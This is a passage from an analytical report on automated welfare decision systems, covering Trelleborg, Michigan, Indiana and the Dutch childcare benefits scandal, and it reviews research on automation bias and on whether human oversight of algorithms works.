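First-time claimants in Trelleborg meet a caseworker in person, according to *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. After that they reapply every month, usually online. The software compares their income and expenses with the previous month's and looks up data from seven public agencies. If a claimant's situation has changed significantly, the software passes the application to a caseworker.

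This rule could have helped Mrs Pell if she had been renewing a claim. Her recorded wages doubled in December, so the software should have stopped, even though nobody had programmed the provision on early wages into it.

*Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) describes how Trelleborg built the program by filming a caseworker at work and coding the same steps. The program logs in to the case system, copies the application into a spreadsheet, checks it against other agencies' data and looks for a current plan for finding work. UiPath, which sells the software, reports in its case study *RPA in the Public Sector* that the program runs early each morning and issues a payment if the decision is favourable.

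The municipality also changed what its staff know about each claimant. The caseworkers who meet claimants specialise in finding them work, while those who decide on payments deal with them by post, phone or online. Claimants no longer had to send proof of their income and expenses, although staff asked roughly one in ten for documents. In May 2019 the municipality began requiring some documents, such as a rent contract, with new applications. If the software stopped, caseworkers would have the claimant's own figures and any records they could look up, but few payslips.

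### How much the software decided

*Handling welfare support with RPA*, a set of slides from Trelleborg's Department of Labour dated October 2018, charts monthly results for January to August. Calculation (*Beräkning*) ranges from 63 to 79 per cent, and decision and payment (*Beslut och utbetalning*) from 26 to 37 per cent. The averages are about 72 and 33 per cent, so the software often calculated the amount and left the decision to a caseworker.

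The chart doesn't show whether these are percentages of all applications or only of online ones. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen cite municipal reports that the software handled 85 per cent of online applications at least partly and 30 per cent entirely. About three quarters of applications came in online, so 30 per cent of those would be less than a quarter of the total. AlgorithmWatch gives a figure of one in three, but for renewals.

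Approvals were easier to automate than refusals. In October 2018 a manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that a refusal can have many possible reasons and that the municipality has to justify the one it gives. The municipality extended the software's role in refusals in June 2019.

Trelleborg has described the system as decision support, because an official remains formally responsible for every case and staff judge whether a claimant is available for work. But in 2017 it also called the software "an objective decision-maker". "Automated decision" seems more accurate when a program approves a payment before anybody arrives at the office.

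### The claim that eleven caseworkers became three

Kaun and Velkova (2019) wrote in *Automating Society*, AlgorithmWatch's survey of European countries, that Trelleborg had reduced its caseworkers from 11 to 3. This is the best-known figure about the municipality. They gave no separate reference for it, but their paragraph begins with a link to an article on the Swedish news site Breakit, which may be the source.

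Eticas Foundation repeats the figure, citing only AlgorithmWatch, and adds that the city was able to "considerably downsize" its social benefits department. Kaun and Velkova do not say this, and elsewhere in the same chapter they mention the "forced relocation" of employees to other parts of the municipality, which suggests that the eight caseworkers stopped processing applications but kept municipal jobs.

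UiPath gives a much smaller figure of two employees freed from repetitive tasks. It quotes Eleonore Schlyter, the unit manager, as saying that the aim was never to reduce staff involvement and that the municipality had moved people to other work.

Both figures could be correct if most of the eight moved because of a reorganisation. Trelleborg had already moved social assistance from its social services department to its labour market department. In *Trelleborgsmodellen*, a master's thesis on the origins of this "Trelleborg model", Höglund Rydén (2019) concluded that the model involved much more than new technology.

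The processing times also make it unlikely that the software alone replaced eight people. According to UiPath, Trelleborg received more than 300 applications a month. Staff had taken three to five minutes to approve an application and up to 17 to refuse one. Even at 17 minutes each, 300 applications would have taken 85 hours a month, less than one caseworker's time at the 120 productive hours assumed for the invented agency. These times may leave out phone calls and requests for documents, but the municipality had also reduced that work by no longer asking most claimants for proof.

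Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen confirm that many caseworkers moved to labour-market work. A group of qualified caseworkers stayed to review refusals, complicated applications and appeals. The staff who moved still check whether claimants have looked for work, which is a condition of the benefit, but there is no sign that they still calculate the amount. Nobody seems to have published the number of people in each group.

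### Working without the software

If the chart's percentages cover all applications, caseworkers still made about two thirds of the decisions in 2018 but did only 28% of the calculations. In an outage, they would have had to make about one and a half times as many decisions and do three and a half times as many calculations. They would have had regular practice at deciding claims, but less at working out the amounts.

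The workload seems manageable. Three caseworkers have about 360 productive hours a month, and 300 applications would take 85 hours at the slowest reported speed. Even at an hour per application, the three could do the work without help. At an hour and a half, they would need a former colleague to join them. That colleague would have to remember the rules, and Södertörn University (2025) reports that many Swedish caseworkers feel they lose specialist knowledge when automated systems change their work.

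This estimate relies on the municipality's own figures, and I know of no published test in which staff worked without the software. But the estimate suggests that Trelleborg could have coped with an outage much better than the invented agency, whose 17 opt-out caseworkers could decide only 2 per cent of its cases. Trelleborg had few claims, and its software passed most decisions to people, including the hard ones. If the municipality had automated 95 per cent of decisions, the same three caseworkers would have had far less practice.

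### Faster decisions and lower spending

The municipality says that applicants got a decision in one day instead of ten. This claim appears in the OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, an entry in a collection of public-sector innovations. The entry seems to use the municipality's own description, and it also reports that everybody who applied online in 2016 got a decision within one working day. The software did not start deciding claims until 2017, so the online form and the reorganised process must have produced most of the gain.

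Other accounts are consistent with this. Schlyter told UiPath that when the department began to review its work in 2014, decisions took eight days on average and up to 20 for new applications. She told AlgorithmWatch that the software took less than a minute to make decisions that could have taken two days. The software ran only once a day, so a claimant might still wait until the next morning.

The 2016 results suggest that staff could decide online claims within a day without the software. They do not show whether three caseworkers could have done this or whether it took all eleven.

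Trelleborg also reported that 450 people left social assistance for work or study in 2017, up from 369 in 2016. This 22 per cent increase matches UiPath's claim that the municipality helped 22 per cent more people. Over the same period, spending on the benefit fell by 11 per cent, from 39.2 million kronor to 34.9 million.

The software probably caused little of the increase in people leaving social assistance. About 168 people had left five years earlier, so most of the increase came before 2017. Claimants also had to attend meetings and follow a plan for finding work. Spending can fall because people find jobs or because eligible people give up or are refused, and the municipality's totals don't distinguish between these causes.

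### Research on several municipalities

Much of the public information about Trelleborg comes from Schlyter, who is the contact on the municipality's slides and the main official quoted by both UiPath and AlgorithmWatch. Their accounts are therefore not fully independent of each other.

Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen spoke to more people, but still mostly within the municipality. They held 11 interviews with two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers, and also spoke to the national association of local authorities. They found that automation largely improved how staff used their discretion. Caseworkers had more time for difficult cases, and one was glad not to have to focus on applicants who might be "disappointed, angry, or threatening".

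The authors also found that caseworkers had a smaller role in making decisions. They did not interview claimants or examine whether the decisions were fair, so their study is better evidence of how staff experienced the change than of whether it benefited claimants.

AlgorithmWatch cites a survey from November 2019 in which 8 per cent of municipalities used some form of automation for social assistance, and only Trelleborg used it to make decisions. In Nacka, near Stockholm, a caseworker considered every decision that the software suggested. Nacka's staff had extra work at first because they had to retype the online applications into the case system.

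In *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, Svensson (2023) compared what five municipalities wanted from automation with what they got. All five used online applications and RPA. She interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers in 2020 and again in 2022. The municipalities had hoped for greater efficiency, but it was doubtful whether they had achieved it, because the new technology took a lot of resources.

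Svensson (2019) was more optimistic about efficiency in *Automatisering*, an earlier article in the journal *Socialvetenskaplig tidskrift*. She found that automation could free resources for other work but might erode the practice of social work. She told AlgorithmWatch that municipalities had modelled their software on how their own social workers processed claims, so it could also copy those workers' assumptions. Svensson (2019) wrote a separate report on automation with Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union for social workers and other graduates, which has criticised Trelleborg's system.

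The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024), also published in *Socialvetenskaplig tidskrift*. The researchers collected 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the municipalities introduced RPA and half from after. Assessments were far less generous afterwards, especially for expenses outside the national norm.

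However, the researchers found no significant relation between RPA use and assessment outcomes. Other changes, such as stricter local policies or a different mix of applications, may explain the drop. If a municipality published only its approval rates before and after automation, people could easily attribute any change to the software.

Stranz and colleagues also concluded that RPA can relieve social workers of some paperwork but that individual assessments still need people. This fits the figures from Trelleborg, where the software handled a far larger share of the calculations than of the decisions. Stockholm University's description of the wider project, *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, lists another question: on what grounds do social workers reconsider the decisions that software suggests? An answer would help show whether they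 still assess claims independently or mostly approve the software's suggestions.

### The union's complaint and the source code

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, the chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked Trelleborg how its software made decisions. He found the answers inadequate and in September 2019 complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises public authorities. He then received screenshots and a flow chart, which he said did not show what led to a refusal. The municipality maintained it had supplied everything he asked for. The Ombudsman had not ruled by autumn 2020.

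Fredrik Ramel, a radio journalist, requested the system's source code under Sweden's freedom of information law. Trelleborg refused, arguing that the code was a trade secret, and the dispute went to court. The case was heard by the regional court of appeal in Gothenburg, according to *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020). In February 2020 the court ruled for Ramel, reasoning that the municipality owned the software, which a supplier had written for its needs, and that disclosure would harm nobody.

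That last point was wrong. Trelleborg released the code without checking it, and it contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the municipality about welfare.

The code was little help in explaining the decisions. It consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some apparently out of date. AlgorithmWatch found that nobody could interpret them with certainty without the data the software used. Caseworkers could not have used these files as a manual during an outage, and would have needed written instructions or colleagues who remembered how to do the calculation.

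### Resignations in Kungsbacka

Kungsbacka, a town 300 kilometres north of Trelleborg, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, and 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. Some later returned, but most left for good, according to AlgorithmWatch. Other accounts give the wrong town for the resignations. For example, Socialpolitik's *Robotisering, hot eller möjlighet?* (2019) places them in Trelleborg, which would suggest that the original system had driven out most of the staff.

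Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation in early 2020, so its social workers did not lose their jobs to software. Their union representative, Inger Grahn, said the social workers doubted that automated decisions were legal and objected to moving social assistance to the department for work. They feared that staff who concentrated on employment would miss other problems, such as those affecting children's welfare.

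An agency can therefore lose much of its manual capacity before the software decides any claims. Kungsbacka lost three quarters of these social workers because of a planned change, whereas skills usually fade over years. The municipality could recruit replacements, but they would need time to learn the local procedures and the families' circumstances.

The Health and Social Care Inspectorate (IVO) later confirmed some of the social workers' fears. After claimants complained, it examined 13 cases in Kungsbacka (IVO, 2020). Six contained no investigation of the claimant's needs, and four contained only investigations dated between 2009 and 2014. Six of the 13 cases involved households with children, and none of those showed that staff had considered the children's needs.

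Claimants normally met an employment officer, not the caseworker who decided their application. The officer did not ask about their family or living situation. IVO considered a conversation with the deciding caseworker necessary for a proper assessment. A caseworker who took over from the software would find the same information missing from the file, however well they knew the rules.

These findings are not evidence against the software itself, and the oldest investigations predate the model by years. IVO also looked at only a few cases in one town, after complaints, so its results don't show how common the problems were elsewhere.

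IVO also criticised how Kungsbacka took applications. The town had warned claimants that once the electronic system started, it would reject any application they had not filled in entirely correctly. In Sweden people can apply for social assistance orally or in writing, and the authority must consider an application even if the applicant doesn't want to use a form. A municipality that automates therefore still needs someone who can take spoken applications, although that person doesn't have to be able to decide them.

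### The change in the law and the present system

Trelleborg began automating decisions before Swedish law clearly allowed municipalities to do so. State agencies gained general permission in 2018, but Kaun and Velkova, along with most authorities that considered the question, took the view that the law on local government let municipal committees delegate decisions only to people. Trelleborg and its lawyers disagreed. The government ordered an inquiry in January 2020, and parliament changed the law in 2022 to let municipalities automate decisions. The change did not settle whether Trelleborg's earlier decisions had been lawful.

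It is unclear whether Trelleborg still uses the system. The latest account seems to be the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Automated decision-making challenges trust in authorities*, an undated profile of Kaun from 2021 or later. It says that the municipality has used automated decisions since 2017. The detailed figures are older than the profile, and the municipality may since have automated more refusals, as it planned to, or replaced the software. An outsider would need to know what share of claims staff decide now, and how many staff still calculate the amounts, to judge whether they could decide every claim by hand today.

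## Agencies that had to bring back manual decisions

Agencies in Michigan, Indiana and the Netherlands had to return decisions to people after an automated or centralised process harmed large numbers of claimants. Michigan's software made decisions itself, while officials in Indiana and the Netherlands still made many of them. All three agencies took much longer to repair the harm than to stop the practice that caused it. Trelleborg has not had to find out whether its caseworkers could manage without their software.

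### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with their employers' and could find a claimant guilty of fraud, demand repayment and add a penalty. According to Bridge Michigan, its designers intended it to run without human oversight. By most accounts, the agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce, around the time of the launch.

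Many of the errors came from averaging, as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and those wages were spread evenly over 13 weeks. People who had lost their jobs partway through the quarter therefore appeared to have worked while claiming benefits.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, less than two years after launching MiDAS. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says that only trained staff have made such findings since then. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a more modest promise, that employees would double-check MiDAS's findings. Double-checking a finding may take less skill than establishing fraud from the wage records and the claimant's account.

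In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had been wrong in 93 per cent of them. A reversed finding meant that the evidence did not support fraud, although the claimant could still have been overpaid by mistake.

Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, said the automated findings violated federal law. He wanted the state to re-examine every fraud case from the period, according to Michigan Public (2016).

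The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had originally averaged the quarterly wages. The error rate was lower than in cases decided by the computer alone, but staff may have seen different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how many errors they caught.

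When the agency finished its review in August 2017, its error rate was 85 per cent for about 40,000 purely automated findings, lower than the usually cited 93 per cent. For some 22,600 cases with staff involvement, it was 44 per cent. That makes about 44,000 wrong findings in total, which roughly fits Bridge Michigan's figure of 40,000 people with valid claims.

In May 2017 the agency had about 13,500 cases left to review and expected to finish by the end of July, or about 4,500 a month. If each case took an hour, as assumed for the invented agency, that work would occupy about 38 caseworkers. The real agency did not publish the actual number of caseworkers or the cost of the review.

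In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the agency had used MiDAS to penalise them without due process (a fair procedure). The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people can in most circumstances sue for money when a state officer violates their rights under the state constitution, according to *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that supported the claimants. The state settled for $20 million that autumn, seven years after it had stopped the automated findings.

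The agency also decided to replace the software. Dale (2023), writing as its director, told the state's auditors that the new system would cost $78 million and be easier to change in a crisis. Most of that is the ordinary price of a computer system, so counting it as the cost of bringing back manual decisions would be misleading.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Before 2007, a family in Indiana that needed food stamps or Medicaid usually dealt with one caseworker at a county office. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to replace this system, a change it called "modernization". Applicants would use the internet or a call centre and send their documents to a central processing site. Software divided each application into tasks and assigned them to whichever workers were free.

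About 1,500 state employees moved to a private contractor in IBM's group. Many of them still worked on benefits, but they were no longer assigned particular families. State officials kept the legal power to make the final decision on eligibility, so the state formally retained some manual capacity. However, officials who signed refusals relied on documents collected and sorted by people they did not know.

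The new process reached its first counties in October 2007 and eventually covered 59 of 92. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that it led to excessive delays in meeting applicants and processing applications. *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, reports that the backlog of documents not matched to a case grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 in February 2009. An applicant could post every payslip on time and still be refused for "failure to cooperate". By 2008 the state was wrongly denying food stamps to 12.2 per cent of applicants, and its overall error rate for the programme had risen from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent in two years.

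Eubanks also reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications from 2006 to 2008, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. The increase is weaker evidence against modernization than it looks, because the first counties did not change over until nearly two years into the 2006–2008 period. A recession also raised the number of applicants. In its defence, IBM blamed the downturn and the floods of 2008, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*. But neither the downturn nor the floods would explain why documents that reached the processing centre did not reach the applicants' files.

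Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the contract, cancelled it in October 2009. The "hybrid" system that replaced it combined the call centres with face-to-face service, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *IBM awarded post-judgment interest to 2017 in long-running dispute*. The state put caseworkers back in local offices but kept much of the technology rather than returning to the old system. The changeover went region by region and reached the last counties in 2012, taking longer than modernization had lasted in many counties.

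Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. In 2012, a trial court found that IBM had not seriously breached the contract and ordered the state to pay it $49.5 million for equipment and for taking over contracts. The state supreme court reversed the finding on breach in 2016. It held that IBM's failures were material when taken together, according to Justia's summary of the judgment, *State v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp*. A judge then awarded the state $128 million in damages, and the supreme court upheld the award in 2019. IBM had to pay more than $70 million after the fees it was owed were subtracted, according to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019).

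The damages are the closest thing to a price for bringing caseworkers back. About $125 million were direct damages, awarded on the premise that the hybrid system was "essentially the same" as what IBM had promised, so IBM should pay what the state had spent to get it. Justice Slaughter disputed this in his partial dissent in the Indiana Supreme Court (2019), pointing out that the hybrid system was more expensive. If Slaughter is right, part of the money paid for a better service than the one Indiana had bought, and an agency that has to restore local caseworkers should expect roughly the same.

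### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch childcare benefit pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority's benefits office can reclaim it later. From 2013 the office used software that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and officials investigated those with high scores. In some investigations they stopped the benefit for whole groups of parents, or reclaimed a full year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Officials made many of the worst decisions themselves, some after the software had given the family a high score and others after fraud investigations that did not depend on it.

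The tax authority had also lost thousands of experienced employees through a voluntary departure scheme in 2016, part of a plan to rely more on data analysis. It is unclear how many of them had worked on benefits. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The country then had to decide, one family at a time, who had been wronged and by how much, and it created a new organisation, UHT, to do this. Each parent who applied got a quick first check and then a full assessment, in which a personal case handler heard the parent's story and reviewed the records for every year of benefit. Parents whom UHT recognised as victims received at least €30,000.

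The Dutch finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026) reports the progress of the work. The last column is the number of applications minus the number of finished assessments. The finished assessments include the cases of about 9,000 parents who chose not to have a full assessment.

| Date | Applications | Assessments finished | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | 29,718 |
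| December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 44,158 |
| December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| December 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 11,772 |
| December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 |

UHT did not reduce the queue substantially until 2024. It worked fastest in its fourth year, when it finished more than 22,000 assessments. An agency that recruits hundreds of people to do unfamiliar work should probably expect a similarly slow start, since the recruits have to learn the rules and experienced staff have to teach them.

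The quick first check was meant to spare parents this wait, but it missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. That is about a third of all recognised victims. The full assessment gave staff more time and information and gave parents more room to explain what had happened.

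At the end of 2025, UHT had 1,889 full-time equivalent staff, 73 fewer than planned. That year it finished 11,739 assessments and about 5,600 objections, or roughly nine cases per full-time post. This is not a fair measure of productivity, because staff also prepared files, ran schemes for children and former partners, and answered the telephone. But reopening a ten-year-old case clearly takes far more work than the hour assumed for a new claim at the hypothetical agency.

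### Objections and damage claims in 2026

Most of the waiting in the Dutch operation is now at later stages. UHT had 8,703 objections open at the end of 2025. In the last four months of that year it finished about 460 a month and received about 450, which reduced the backlog by only 51. When a committee advises on an objection, the law gives UHT 12 weeks to decide, extendable once by six weeks, but the committee's advice alone took 21 weeks on average.

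Funding did not solve UHT's staff shortage. The agency tried to recruit senior lawyers but reported minimal results because of competition from other employers. In February 2025 it began a pilot in which a team from an outside company handled objections. The pilot ended that September without speeding up the work, partly because of computer problems and difficulties handing over cases.

Old records caused further delays. Some files ran to more than a thousand pages, and staff had to black out other people's details before sharing them, which took 91 days on average in 2025. UHT had also promised parents a "personal file" with nearly every document about all their benefits. Compiling one took so long that most requests stayed in the queue, and an advisory committee told UHT to give up on them.

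Records also affected who received compensation. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had been compensated wrongly. Part of the dispute concerns a database of letters sent and received, which UHT had not used in its assessments. Without proof that the tax authority had asked a parent for documents, UHT might conclude that the authority had stopped the benefit without investigating.

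In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, rejected the figure. She argued that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to repeat the assessments because doing so would be impractical and would alarm parents who had been promised certainty. The number of mistaken awards will therefore probably remain unknown.

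Parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation can claim additional damages, for instance for a lost home or job. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. A committee that assessed each loss individually gave about 550 opinions in 2025 and had around 9,000 parents waiting, so clearing the queue at that rate would have taken some 16 years. The government estimated 10 to 20 years. The government now steers parents towards two faster routes that use fixed amounts for common losses. Parents can still choose an individual calculation, but they must then show that the benefit problems caused their losses.

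The fixed amounts are a sensible response to the queue, but they also mean the state has partly given up judging each family's case separately, because it could not find enough people to do so within a reasonable time.

Even the faster routes are behind schedule. SGH, a foundation that builds a claim around the parent's story, completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675, as Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September. Four in five parents choose SGH over the government's digital service, which can make an offer in about a month. Parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim, according to *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions that cites the newspaper Trouw.

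The government wants to make a proposal to every parent entitled to additional damages by the end of 2027. In October 2026 it told parliament that this target was at risk because objections and damage claims were progressing slowly, according to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). More claims may follow, because on 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. On 3 December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling.

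### Time, cost and what made a return possible

The table lists the end of the harmful practice separately from the work that followed. The costs cover different things, so they can't be added up or ranked.

| | Harmful practice stopped | Later work | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | August 2015, after 22 months | Review of old findings until August 2017 | $20 million settlement |
| Indiana | Contract cancelled in October 2009, after two years of operation | Local caseworkers restored by 2012 | $128 million in damages to the state, less nearly $50 million owed to IBM |
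| Netherlands | Late 2019, after more than a decade | Assessments until the end of 2025, damages until at least the end of 2027 | €6.9 billion up to the end of 2025 |

The Dutch total includes compensation, support from municipalities and debts that the state took over. Payments resulting from the first check and the full assessment account for just over €1.7 billion of it. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation. Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for what an agency spent on hiring and training people to decide by hand in any of the three cases.

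Michigan could stop quickly because its software imposed penalties, so pausing it did not harm claimants. Indiana had to keep paying for people's food and medical care throughout the changeover, so it could not end the old process everywhere on the same day. Most contingency plans would not have helped either state because they focus on restoring software, and both states' systems were running.

Former staff probably helped Indiana most. Many of its caseworkers had moved to the contractor but still worked on the same benefits, and only two or three years had passed since they last had their own cases. The Dutch operation had no former staff to bring back, because nobody had ever assessed a decade of damage to a family. Its case handlers eventually did this well, and parents gave them an average mark of 8.2 out of 10 in the third quarter of 2025. By March 2026 only about 33 full-time posts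 remained for them, and UHT was cutting these too. If the objections or court rulings lead to another round of assessments, UHT may have to train people again.

Court orders did less to bring back manual decisions than the size of the judgments suggests. Michigan stopped its automated findings under pressure from lawsuits and the press, seven years before its supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages. Indiana's governor cancelled the contract before either side sued. In the Netherlands, judges ordered UHT 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times. By the end of 2025, it had paid more than €59 million in penalties for late decisions.

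In June 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A fine can make an agency prioritize one family's case over another's, but it can't give the agency more senior lawyers. A legal right to a human decision by a deadline has the same weakness if the agency doesn't already employ the people to make it.

Australia's aged care system may become a more recent example once the promised process for overruling its tool is available. Its assessors are still in place, so the return to manual decisions should be far quicker than in any of these three examples.

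### What appeals had done in the meantime

People could appeal in all three places while the errors were happening. In Michigan, claimants had 30 days to contest a fraud finding. But the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and some learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The state audit that FOX 17 reported also found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

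Indiana's refusals had a similar defect. Notices that cited failure to cooperate did not identify the missing document, so applicants could not easily prove that they had sent it. In 2012, more than two years after the contract ended, the state supreme court held in *Perdue v. Gargano* that such notices violated due process.

When Dutch parents appealed childcare benefit decisions, judges mostly agreed with the tax authority. Until October 2019, the Council of State accepted that a parent who could not prove part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. Parents could therefore reach a competent human with full authority over their case and still lose. This weakens the assumption that a human alternative protects people as long as it has enough staff, because caseworkers and judges will apply a harsh law, or a harsh prevailing interpretation of it, as faithfully as a program does.

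Appeals worked better after the law changed. UHT ruled at least partly in the parent's favour in 37 per cent of its formal decisions on objections, and it settled thousands of other objections by agreement.

### Agencies that recovered quietly

These cases are well known because they went badly enough to lead to lawsuits, audits and a parliamentary inquiry. If a city's benefit program failed and caseworkers decided a week's claims on paper, few people would have reason to write about it. The times and costs in the table are therefore probably higher than those of a typical return to manual decisions. They are more useful for identifying what can delay an agency, such as missing records or a shortage of lawyers, than for estimating how long the average agency would need.

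The bias could also work in the other direction, because some agencies may still be making automated errors that no one has noticed, or may have tried to bring people back and failed without attracting attention. In Michigan, the computer issued wrong fraud findings for nearly two years, and another 16 months passed before the public learned how many were wrong.

Governments could reduce this uncertainty by recording each time an agency suspends a decision system for more than a few days. The record would need the date, the number of cases staff took over and how long the queue took to return to normal. US federal agencies recently withdrew several AI uses because of OMB's deadline, which would have been a good opportunity to collect these figures.

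## Experiments on people who review automated decisions

Michigan's unemployment agency made thousands of wrong fraud findings, even in cases where staff took part. Case studies like this one rarely show why reviewers miss errors. In an experiment, researchers can choose which of the machine's answers are wrong and count how often people accept the wrong ones.

Reviewers with automation bias can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. An official would make this error by confirming the refusal after seeing Mrs Pell's two December payments. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system raised no alert. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

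Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. An official might check a fraud warning about a native-born claimant but accept the same warning about an immigrant. The official would then correct the machine's errors for some groups but not for others.

### Green's case against human oversight

In Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. He sorted them into three approaches:

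- Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Broadly, the official must be able to disagree with the software, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

Green argues that none of the three reliably protects people. Agencies can avoid the first by adding a token reviewer, and a person usually already makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. Discretion often makes decisions worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Meaningful involvement is also unreliable, because explanations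 can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a risk score but let judges use it in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can't change any sentence has no purpose. Oversight also gives leaders somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

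Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to obtain public approval before using it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly concludes that governments should not rely on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

Green's own evidence is mixed, since he cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the rest concerns predictions that a judge can't check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas an official can look up when Mrs Pell's employer paid her. Michigan's later reviewers overturned thousands of findings, so people can find some kinds of error when an agency asks them to look.

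An override that makes predictions less accurate may not be harmful, since a judge may be weighing something that the score leaves out. This would not excuse treating defendants differently by race.

The claim about legitimacy is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what governments would have done without oversight rules. Some might have rejected the software, while others might have used it with no reviewer. Green objects to treating a reviewer as sufficient protection, but he does not want agencies to hand decisions over to software either.

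### Following the machine and ignoring it

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

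The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result but also found selective adherence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and found neither bias. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

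These experiments find automation bias only when people trust algorithms more than experts. Someone who trusts both equally, and too much, would show no automation bias on this test but would still confirm Mrs Pell's refusal.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers prevent discrimination. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

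About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which kind they had, but both groups followed the advice to the same extent. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

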